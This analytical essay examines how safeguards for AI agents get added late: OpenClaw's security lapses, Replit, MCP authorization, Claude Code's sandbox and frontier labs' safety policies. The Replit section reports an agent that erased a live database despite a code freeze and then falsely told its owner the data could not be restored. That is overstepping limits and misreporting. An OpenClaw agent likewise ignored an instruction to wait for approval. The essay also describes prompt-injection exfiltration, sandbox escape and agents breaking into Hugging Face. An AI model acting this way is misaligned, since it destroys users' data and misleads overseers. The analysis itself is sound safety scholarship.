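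Attackers also used OpenClaw as a ready-made tool for intrusion. In January, someone tampered with an AI coding assistant called Cline, and as a result thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw with full system access. The owners had not agreed to install it, so the warnings in OpenClaw's documents could not have reached them.

Matt Schlicht had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and said he hadn't written any of the code. In less than a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents. In early February the security firm Wiz reported that outsiders could get into Moltbook's database, which held private messages, email addresses and the keys that agents used to log in. Agents on the site were also constantly exposed to text from strangers, and some of these agents had access to private files and could send messages. Willison calls that combination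 the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker who can put text in front of such an agent can get it to send out the private data.

### Why containment came late

Safety came last in OpenClaw without anyone having to decide that it should. A laboratory has several stages before release when someone can ask whether the safeguards are ready, but Steinberger built on other companies' finished models and released his tool in the month he began it, almost as soon as it first ran. He had no staff to try the agent on, so he learned about its failures from friends, and later from strangers who had already given it their passwords.

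Users tested OpenClaw on their own computers. An agent like this is useful because it knows its owner's mail, calendar and files, so a trial with empty accounts proves little. Yue's instruction to wait for approval had worked in a small practice inbox, but it failed in her real one because that inbox was much bigger. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that these systems become both more fun and more dangerous as people give them more access. A sandbox makes an agent less dangerous but also less fun, which new users notice right away.

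Contributors mostly send what they want to use. The release that made the login compulsory also let the agent send and receive Telegram stickers, and added guides for installing it on several cloud services and on a Raspberry Pi, a small, very cheap computer. Each guide brought in people with less experience running a server. Volunteers also sent security fixes, and Steinberger counted 34 of them around that release. But a volunteer can add a sticker feature without making anyone else change their habits, while isolation by default would have broken other people's setups. Steinberger later wrote that some of the hardening took features away from ordinary users.

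Nobody could shut OpenClaw down for all its users. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off for everyone while engineers repair it. Steinberger could publish a new version, but he couldn't make anybody install it, and if he had deleted the project, thousands of copies would have remained. The project did control its marketplace, ClawHub, so it could block malicious skills for all future downloads within days of the audit, but it couldn't remove skills that users had already installed.

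These explanations are inferences from one project's history, and NanoClaw shows that a hobbyist can choose otherwise. They still predict which safeguards will be late. A safeguard that takes nothing away from users, such as requiring a code to approve strangers, can be on by default early, but one that removes what attracted them will probably stay optional.

### The defence of building in public

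Steinberger warned users about the main risks before OpenClaw spread. The January guide opened by calling an agent with command-line access "spicy" and stated that no perfectly secure setup existed. It told users to keep secrets out of the agent's reach and to run sensitive commands in a sandbox, and it gave settings for a read-only agent.

Many people didn't read the warning, or couldn't judge it. Shea-Blymyer thought most average users were unlikely to understand the technical problems fully. James Wilson, the technology editor of a security news show, said he wouldn't be comfortable using such an agent without isolation, but that a lot of people were starting it on their laptops. Safe default settings also protect users who don't read the warning.

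The open code gives Steinberger a better argument. Outsiders could inspect all of it, and many fixed the flaws they found. In early February, the project made O'Reilly, who had found the exposed control pages, its lead security adviser. The February 22 version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) describes a command that users can run to check their own installation for common mistakes. Nvidia and Tencent contributed engineers, and OpenAI supplied a tool that looks for flaws. Steinberger wrote that incoming reports had dropped significantly as the code improved. That is his account of his own project, and bounty hunters may also have lost interest, but a closed project of the same size would hardly have received so much free work.

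He also objected to how some researchers tested it. For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found failures that he conceded were ugly. They had given the agents administrator rights, disabled their guardrails and used no sandbox, and he complained that they presented the results as what users get out of the box. He is right about the administrator rights and the guardrails, but his complaint about the sandbox is less convincing because the default installation didn't have one either.

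He added that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also gives those people access to its tools, and that he designed it this way. In its published trust model, the project assumes one trusted owner for each gateway and advises groups whose members don't all trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials. This design is reasonable for a personal assistant, but it only covers people who talk to the agent. The agent may also read emails from people its owner doesn't trust.

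Shea-Blymyer thought it was good that this was happening among hobbyists first, because everyone would learn a lot before companies tried it. Goertzel makes a similar case for experimenting on weak systems, and the project did produce many lessons in a few months. But Goertzel had in mind systems too weak to do lasting damage, and an agent with its owner's passwords can do such damage even with a mediocre model. Companies also soon followed. Shea-Blymyer spoke in February, and Steinberger wrote in his account of the spring that companies were already running OpenClaw in production.

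### Security in late 2026

The program is much safer than it was in January. According to the October version of OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own computer, and groups can use the agent only if its owner has listed them. The page also lists exceptions, such as ready-made container images, which accept connections from other computers, so their users need to set up a login carefully.

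Trail of Bits, a software auditing firm, confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). It rated two of them high severity and none critical, and the developers fixed everything they could act on. In some cases, a permission that applied to the first step of a task didn't always carry over to later steps, and an agent in the middle of a long job could keep access that its owner had just withdrawn. A team that designs permissions before writing features can check them in one place, while developers working on an existing program have to find every path where a check is missing.

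Meanwhile the project keeps getting easier to install. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, lets new users start talking to an agent sooner by postponing the complicated settings, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. The release also added a password store and a sandbox for untrusted code, but the store doesn't encrypt passwords on disk and the sandbox is off by default. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described the agent as a major security challenge for companies, though very useful.

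Updates can't undo some of the damage. Anyone who copied a user's messages from an open control page in January still has them, and a stolen password works until its owner changes it. Users who never update still run the January code, with the sandbox off and perhaps without a login. Scanning has also created work for the ClawHub team, which handled around 460 appeals in one month from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

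Access is the hardest thing to take back. People adopted OpenClaw as an assistant that can reach everything on their computer, and they have built routines around that. If the developers turned the sandbox on for everyone tomorrow, a user whose agent reads his morning mail and books his trains would find that it could no longer do either, and he would know how to turn the sandbox off.

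## Replit and the Model Context Protocol: boundaries added after release

Professional teams also release products before adding standard boundaries. Replit, which hosts apps and offers an AI agent that writes them, let its agent reach customers' live data. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, without shared rules on who may use those tools. Each got its boundary only after people were using it, so the two cases can help test the common claim that late fixes cost far more than early ones.

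### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days using Replit's agent to build a front-end app for a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code and returned to find that it had erased the database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a repost of a press article. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

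Nothing outside the conversation enforced either request, and the same was true of Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent. Lemkin had built everything inside Replit, including the database, and the agent that wrote his code could also run commands on the database his app was using.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that the rollback worked, according to his post in LatestLY. The Stack quotes Replit's description of the feature, which covers database changes as well as code. So Replit had a working safeguard, and its customer nearly didn't use it because he asked the agent and got a wrong answer. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

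Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20, two days after Lemkin's post. He wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, the one that serves real users, and that this should never be possible. NDTV reports that he promised a refund and an investigation. Fortune (2025) lists the new safeguards he announced: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode.

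With separate databases, the agent works on test data and has no credential for the live data, so a mistaken deletion affects only test records. The planning-only mode lets a customer discuss changes with the agent before it can make any, so the agent can't go ahead even if it ignores a request to show the changes first. Neither protects a customer who publishes the agent's work without checking it. If the agent writes an update that deletes old contacts and the owner approves it for the live app, the contacts are still deleted.

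Masad wrote that his team had started rolling out the separation that weekend. A company under public criticism has reason to stress its speed, and his announcement doesn't show how long existing apps had to wait or whether the work was already under way. Still, Replit was well placed to make the change. Programmers have kept test data apart from live data for decades, so its engineers could use a known method. Replit also hosts both the apps and their databases, so it could make the change itself instead of asking thousands of users to do it. The delay mostly hurt the customer, and it would have hurt him much more if the rollback had failed.

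### A standard without rules for access

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for messages between AI applications and tools. A developer wraps a tool, such as a calendar or a database, in a program called an MCP server, and any application that supports MCP can then use it. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools would take 200 separate connectors without a shared standard, but takes only 30 pieces of MCP software, one for each application and each tool.

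The first version of the Model Context Protocol, dated November 5, 2024, did not include authentication (checking who is calling) or authorization (deciding what the caller may do). The protocol's *Overview* (2024) said the maintainers were considering ways to add them, and that developers could agree on their own arrangements in the meantime.

The first version of MCP had no standard way to restrict access to a server, which made sense for its intended use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees MCP, Anthropic designed it for a single application connecting to a server on the same computer. The owner of a laptop has already logged in, so a second login would add little. But the first version also let applications reach servers over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Developers could therefore put a tool on the open internet more than four months before there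 was a standard way to restrict access to it.

The Model Context Protocol added a standard authorization framework on March 26, 2025, according to its list of changes. The framework is based on OAuth 2.1, a version of the method behind most "sign in and allow access" screens. The user signs in to a service and approves a request, and the program receives a token that lets it act for the user without seeing the password. The protocol's rules made authorization optional in this version, and developers who chose to use it over HTTP were asked to follow the framework. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who measured MCP servers in 2026, instead describe OAuth as mandatory from this version on.

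The new rules also had a design problem. Their main example had the MCP server issue tokens as well as run the tool. If the tool belonged to another service, the server had to obtain that service's token, issue its own, and track which matched which. Eight days later Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, pointed out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that OAuth already treats issuing tokens and accepting them as separate roles. In den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a developer describes the obstacles he kept running into when trying to connect prototypes to GitHub and to Microsoft's login service. On April 7 localden (2025) proposed in *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* that servers rely on an outside identity provider.

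The Model Context Protocol's maintainers adopted the separation between issuing and checking tokens on June 18, 2025, after work with people from Microsoft, Okta and many other companies. An MCP server now normally only checks tokens, and an application has to name the server it wants a token for. Without that second rule, a malicious server might obtain a token and use it elsewhere. Twelve weeks after the March version, developers who had built a token issuer to follow it had a component that the standard no longer called for.

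The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol made smaller changes. It added another way for applications to find the right login service, and it lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more as it needs them. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as the more widely implemented.

### What developers had built by 2026

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet by searching for signs of MCP and then sending each candidate an opening message. They sorted the servers by how they controlled access:

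| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The first row is less serious than it looks, because most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone who could connect could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

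Servers with OAuth had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 and found 325 flaws, at least one on every server. They chose these servers because they could test them safely from start to finish, so the result may not hold for other OAuth servers. The most common flaws, found on 96.6% of the tested servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets an application register with a login service without a person setting it up. The March 2025 rules had strongly recommended this feature because developers can't know in advance every server an application will connect to. But an attacker can also register an application and lure a user into approving it.

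*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit by one independent researcher, found in July 2026 that 91.8% of 414 servers had no OAuth. That figure includes servers with a fixed key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without access controls. When he checked again after about three days, 41.6% of the servers from the previous round had disappeared. He takes this as a sign of hasty deployment, but people also shut down experiments when they finish them.

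Neither study dates the servers, so the missing rules of 2024 may not explain all of this. Many of the servers' builders probably started after March 2025 and skipped a safeguard that was available but optional. It is still optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

The version of July 28, 2026 tightened the rules for those who do use them. When a reply names the login service that sent it, an application must check that name, and it may not reuse credentials issued by one service with another. The new version also deprecates dynamic client registration, so new software shouldn't adopt it. The replacement is a published description of each application, which a login service can look up. The same version requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so the maintainers can't remove dynamic registration before the summer of 2027,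 more than two years after they recommended it.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a good reason to wait. In the protocol's release candidate post (2026), they presented the deprecation policy as a way to change the standard without breaking what people had built. By then, MCP's official software kits were getting more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the number of developers is far smaller, but still much too large to contact each one individually.

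In their July 2026 announcement, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. They also acknowledged that moving to the new version takes work, especially for developers who relied on session identifiers, which linked one request to the next. The maintainers removed these identifiers mainly to let large services spread requests over many machines, so adding security late accounts for only part of the migration work.

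### Do late fixes cost far more?

The belief that errors cost more to fix later comes largely from Barry Boehm, a software engineer who published a cost curve in 1981. It used data from large projects of the 1970s at companies including IBM and Bell Labs. In those projects, the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold between the statement of requirements and the last stages before delivery, while in small projects it rose less. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals based on the same mistake.

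*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect back to Boehm's book or related work. One table it examined cited nine "studies" of the cost, but only Boehm's used real project data. The paper then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose programmers had logged the minutes they spent on defects.

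They didn't find a hundredfold increase in the time it took to fix errors. For errors that dated from before development began, the median fix took 10 minutes when developers caught them at the design inspection and 11 minutes at the system test. Errors in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review, 33 when programmers combined their code, and 24 at the system test. They found a statistically reliable increase only for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix during a review of the requirements and 24 minutes, three times as long, during tests of individual units.

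These projects were mostly small, lasting a median of about two months, and all used a disciplined method developed and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. More importantly for agents, the data stop before delivery. The study therefore gives Boehm's critics good evidence that an error can be left for a few weeks in a well-run project, but it doesn't cover boundaries added after release. Menzies and colleagues also allow that early decisions about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change.

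The owner of a single program can fix a defect in it alone, but a boundary missing from something other people build on has to be added to their work too. Suppose adding a login to a server takes two days. If 3,000 developers have each built a server without one, adding it to all of them takes 6,000 days, or about 27 years of one person's work. The total work depends on how many people have built without the boundary and hardly at all on how long it has been missing, so it would be just as large if all 3,000 had built their servers last week.

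Even this calculation overstates how much work an early start would have saved, because the 3,000 developers would still have had to add a login. If that had taken one day each, waiting added 3,000 days, and the late fix took twice as long as an early one would have. Nobody has measured the real ratio for MCP. An early rule can also be wrong, as the March 2025 rule on the token issuer was, and then developers have to implement both the rule and its replacement. But Parecki's knowledge of OAuth let him notice that problem within days, so the maintainers could probably have avoided much of it by asking specialists before they published the rules.

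One team at Replit could add the missing separation for everyone, because the company runs the platform. MCP's missing rules affected thousands of programs with different owners, some of whom have surely stopped maintaining them. Those servers may stay open indefinitely, however much MCP's maintainers spend. The number of outsiders who will have to change their own work is a better guide to what a project can postpone than Boehm's curve.

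### A sandbox that allowed more autonomy

Adding containment after release can also take little effort, and even be popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025 and by default asked its user before editing files or running most commands. Users who have to approve dozens of requests soon stop reading them. In October 2025 Anthropic described an optional sandbox for the agent in an engineering post, *Beyond permission prompts*. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in the project folder and contact approved internet addresses without asking. The operating system blocks everything else unless the user allows it.

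Anthropic reported that its own staff saw 84% fewer approval requests with the sandbox. At that rate, a programmer who used to get 100 requests a day would get 16, and would have time to read them. The figure comes from the company selling the product, and it measures interruptions rather than accidents. But it makes sense that people would accept this safeguard, because it saves them work, which means its safety tax may even be negative.

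Adding the sandbox after release did little harm here because it wraps around the agent's commands, so nobody had to rebuild their projects to use it. A coding agent also does most of its work in one folder, so a sandbox limits its usefulness less than it limits OpenClaw's. Asking for fewer approvals is safe only if the sandbox restricts access to both files and the network. An agent with free access to the network could send out a stolen password, and one with free access to files could change the settings that confine it. The most important things also have to be out of the agent's reach. If Lemkin's project folder had contained the password to his live database, and the list of approved addresses had included that database, the agent could have deleted his contacts from inside the sandbox without asking for approval.

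## Company policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds

Replit and the maintainers of MCP added boundaries when people were already using their products. Frontier developers have tried to decide in advance when to add safeguards, by writing policies that tie them to capability thresholds. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require large developers to publish one.

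### From a named danger to a required safeguard

Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if the company can describe a plausible route to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must also be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair. On this basis OpenAI tracks help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

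A model is "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a slower study, such as one in a biology laboratory.

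If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a report on how the harm could happen, the safeguards against each path to harm, and the evidence that those safeguards work. The advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. A "High" model cannot be released until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has at least defined what adequate safeguards would be.

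How much protection the policy requires depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomed the attention to models that act against their developer's intentions during internal use, but complained that the policy generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. It concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because a company could say it has the safeguard whether its filter stops 90% of dangerous requests or 99.9%. Someone who tries 1,000 times will get about 100 answers past the first filter and about one past the second.

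### The stage at which safeguards fall due

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) set different deadlines from OpenAI's.

| Policy and level | During training | Before staff use the model | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" in cybersecurity | Security against theft | Safeguards against the model itself, if the use is large-scale | Safeguards against misuse |
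| OpenAI, "Critical" | Halt until the company has defined adequate safeguards, then apply them | Already due | Already due |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Adequate security for the weights | Nothing further | Adequate safeguards and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate safeguards and a safety case, if the use is high-risk | Adequate safeguards and a safety case |
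| Anthropic, automated AI research | Delay only in certain competitive situations | The same, plus a public risk analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly greater risk | The same, plus a public risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

Under Google DeepMind's policy, the company can keep training a model that reaches the cyberattack level, and staff can use it, with no new requirement except adequate security for its weights. The company argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse such a model. But an agent can also attack a target without being told to. Google DeepMind covers this risk under separate levels for AI research and for models that can get around basic oversight, which include internal use that it considers high-risk. Even at those levels, the policy doesn't require safeguards such as monitoring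 during further training.

OpenAI's "Critical" level is the strictest in the table because it applies to development. However, the 2025 policy didn't define the safeguards for that level, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached it. In August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the level for a model called Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Engineers can't build to an unwritten standard, so companies also need to allow time to write the policy. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the level, because it can't always predict what will suit models beyond today's.

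Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment, as the company explained in November. This rule is easier to apply than a capability threshold, because a company always knows when it is about to give its staff access to a model but may be unsure for months whether the model has become dangerous. Research runs still need a separate safeguard, because the rule takes effect only at deployment, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring all of those runs when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

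### How far below the danger to set the trigger

How early a company has to start building a safeguard depends on the safeguard's lead time L, the interval between tests E, and the time D in which the capability doubles. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. The next test reveals this E months later, and the engineers need another L months. During those L + E months the capability doubles (L + E)/D times, so the trigger has to sit that many halvings below the dangerous level:

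trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(L + E)/D)

Suppose L is 6 months, E is 2 months and D, the doubling time, is 4 months. Capability doubles twice in the eight months of L + E, so the trigger must be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous when it can do a hacking job that would take an expert 40 hours, the company has to start building safeguards once a model can do a 10-hour job.

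Now suppose the planners thought the capability doubled every 7 months, when it actually doubles every 4. They would set the trigger at about 45% of the dangerous level, or 18 hours. The model would go from the trigger to the dangerous level in 4.6 months, but the safeguard might not be ready for 8 months, leaving the company with a dangerous model and no safeguard for up to 3.4 months. Even if the company tested the model on the day it passed the trigger, the safeguard would be 1.4 months late.

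The two doubling times are close to those implied by an example in Anthropic's policy, which supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Threefold growth a year is a doubling about every 7.6 months. Together, the two kinds of progress produce ninefold growth a year, a doubling about every 3.8 months. Planners who counted only the growth in computing power would therefore make nearly the mistake described above. Anthropic gives these growth rates only to explain a definition, and more computing power doesn't translate directly into more capability. The lead time, the test interval and the 40-hour job are also illustrations.

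In practice, companies have tested less often than every two months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished its 2024 tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the extra days improved the tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, or less if a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold sooner. With a six-month lead time and a four-month doubling time, lengthening the interval from three months to six lowers the necessary trigger from 21% of the dangerous level to 12.5%.

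In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer between its models and the threshold because its tests couldn't establish one with confidence. If capability doubles every four months, a sixfold buffer lasts a little over ten months. Anthropic had good reasons for both changes, since a rushed test or an invented buffer is of little use, but together they left longer gaps between tests and no stated margin to cover them.

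Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should warn it if a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. These thresholds account for the time between assessments, but not necessarily for the time needed to build a safeguard. If tests run every two months and capability doubles every four, the alert threshold would be about 71% of the critical level, and the developer would have two months to build a safeguard that takes six. The shortfall matters most for new kinds of safeguard. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse protections from earlier ones, and Google DeepMind (2025) applies some measures before a model reaches any critical level, so these safeguards need almost no additional time to build.

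The formula assumes that a dangerous capability grows steadily and can be measured, and both assumptions may be wrong. A new training method might take a model from 20% of the dangerous level to 120% in one step, and a trigger at 25% would then give no warning. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Once a model answers every question on a test correctly, a model twice as good gets the same score, so the tester can no longer tell how close it is to the dangerous level. A test that finds only half of what a model can do shortens the warning by one doubling, or four months in the example. D may also shrink as AI systems do more of the research, and a trigger based on last year's D would then be too high.

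### A safeguard for an unconfirmed danger

Anthropic had trouble judging risk from its biology tests. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the release safeguards at the third level, ASL-3, were mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

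In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution, without having confirmed that the models had crossed the threshold. Since October 2024, its rules had already required a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the threshold or the stricter safeguards were in place. The safeguards were therefore required as soon as the company could no longer rule out the danger. When models already reach the top scores on the available tests, this is probably the only kind of threshold that puts safeguards in place before the dangerous capability arrives, because proving the danger may take longer than building the next model.

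Anthropic could act on a suspicion because it had started building the safeguards long before. On October 15, 2024, it published plans to control access, filter requests and answers in real time, recheck answers later with slower models, and respond quickly when someone found a way around the filters. The safeguards went live about seven months later. Teams were already working on them in October, so the six-month lead time in the example above is not excessive. However, Anthropic may have finished some parts earlier and waited for a model that needed them.

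Anthropic also found that it could introduce the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. They block a narrow range of dangerous content that most customers never ask for, so they resemble OpenClaw's approval of unknown senders more than its sandbox.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3. Of the insiders who might steal a model, the policy had exempted the company from stopping only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. From May 14, it exempted the company from stopping any sophisticated insider. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons danger comes far more from large numbers of users getting past the filters than from a few employees stealing a model. This is plausible, but changing the requirement in the month it fell due will make people wonder whether Anthropic could have met the old one.

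Anthropic took a similar approach to AI research. On February 10, 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating this work, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for all models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Publishing a report is a much easier precaution than building a new safeguard.

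### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Two weeks after that judgement, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The original had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

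Under the recommendations, a developer whose models can automate AI research should, for example, have a strong argument that neither a leading state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could steal the models and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to work towards these standards and campaign for them, but it does not promise to stop if it falls short.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected, so its caution did little to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness. The safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research institute RAND has described a security standard that should stop the most capable state attackers, and considers it "currently not possible".

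Anthropic changed the pledge because it worried that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for changing the text instead.

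Critics objected that Anthropic's pledge had been valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional and had stated when the company would pause. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on equivalent promises from others, it could have written that, and called the change to a conditional policy "massive".

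Anthropic's argument is strongest where a safeguard can't be built. Promising to wait for it would then mean stopping indefinitely, and whether that helps depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Vague thresholds are a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic dealt with vagueness in May 2025 by introducing the ASL-3 safeguards early and could have done so again. The timing also supports the critics. Those safeguards had been manageable, so the company gave up its promise to pause before keeping it had required much sacrifice.

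Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or would dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the rivals close to that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

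These commitments don't cover a close race in which only some companies have strong safeguards. Suppose three companies are within a few months of automating AI research. One has excellent containment, one has almost none, and Anthropic is somewhere in between. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, because it has no clear lead and its rivals don't all have strong safeguards. A delay would be hardest to choose in this situation, and a firm promise would do the most good.

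Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause. The July version of its policy adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, which the company says it did independently of any safety incident. So Anthropic has slowed down without being obliged to, though six weeks is short compared with the lead time of ASL-3.

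Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can use these documents to see that a safeguard is late, but not to hold back the model.

### Rivals as a reason for weaker safeguards

OpenAI wrote its own exception for competition ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

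The reasoning for misuse is that if anyone can download an equally capable model that helps with cyberattacks, a criminal whom OpenAI refuses will use that one instead. Strict filters then inconvenience honest security researchers and stop few attacks. The condition about overall risk is important because a second unprotected model adds harm if it is easier to use or available to more people.

The argument doesn't hold when the model itself is the danger. An agent that escapes from OpenAI's sandbox does damage whether or not a rival's agent has escaped too, and weaker monitoring at one laboratory doesn't make monitoring at another less useful. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish this danger from misuse. Google DeepMind partly does. When it judges safeguards against misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them, but its list of factors for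 AI research and misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, leaves that out.

The requirement to stay more protective than a rival sets a low minimum if the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 40%. OpenAI could go down to 50% and still be more protective, provided it had concluded that the overall risk wouldn't rise. A third company with a similar clause could then point to OpenAI's 50% and settle for 45%. Both companies would be following their rules, and both would still be more protective than the first competitor.

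OpenAI's advisory group already weighs the risk from other companies' deployments in its ordinary decisions, without having to meet the clause's conditions or make a public announcement. Anthropic has a stricter procedure. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must explain the comparison, and Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the report.

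Competition therefore weakens any company's promise to put safeguards first, because waiting puts the company at a disadvantage while the benefit depends partly on what its rivals do. A promise that applies regardless of rivals' actions may be too hard to keep, as Anthropic decided. A promise that depends on those actions requires each company to know how dangerous the others' unreleased models are and how well they are contained, which companies rarely disclose. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditional commitments apply.

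OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom, the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would be part of shared standards that let companies keep developing stronger models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

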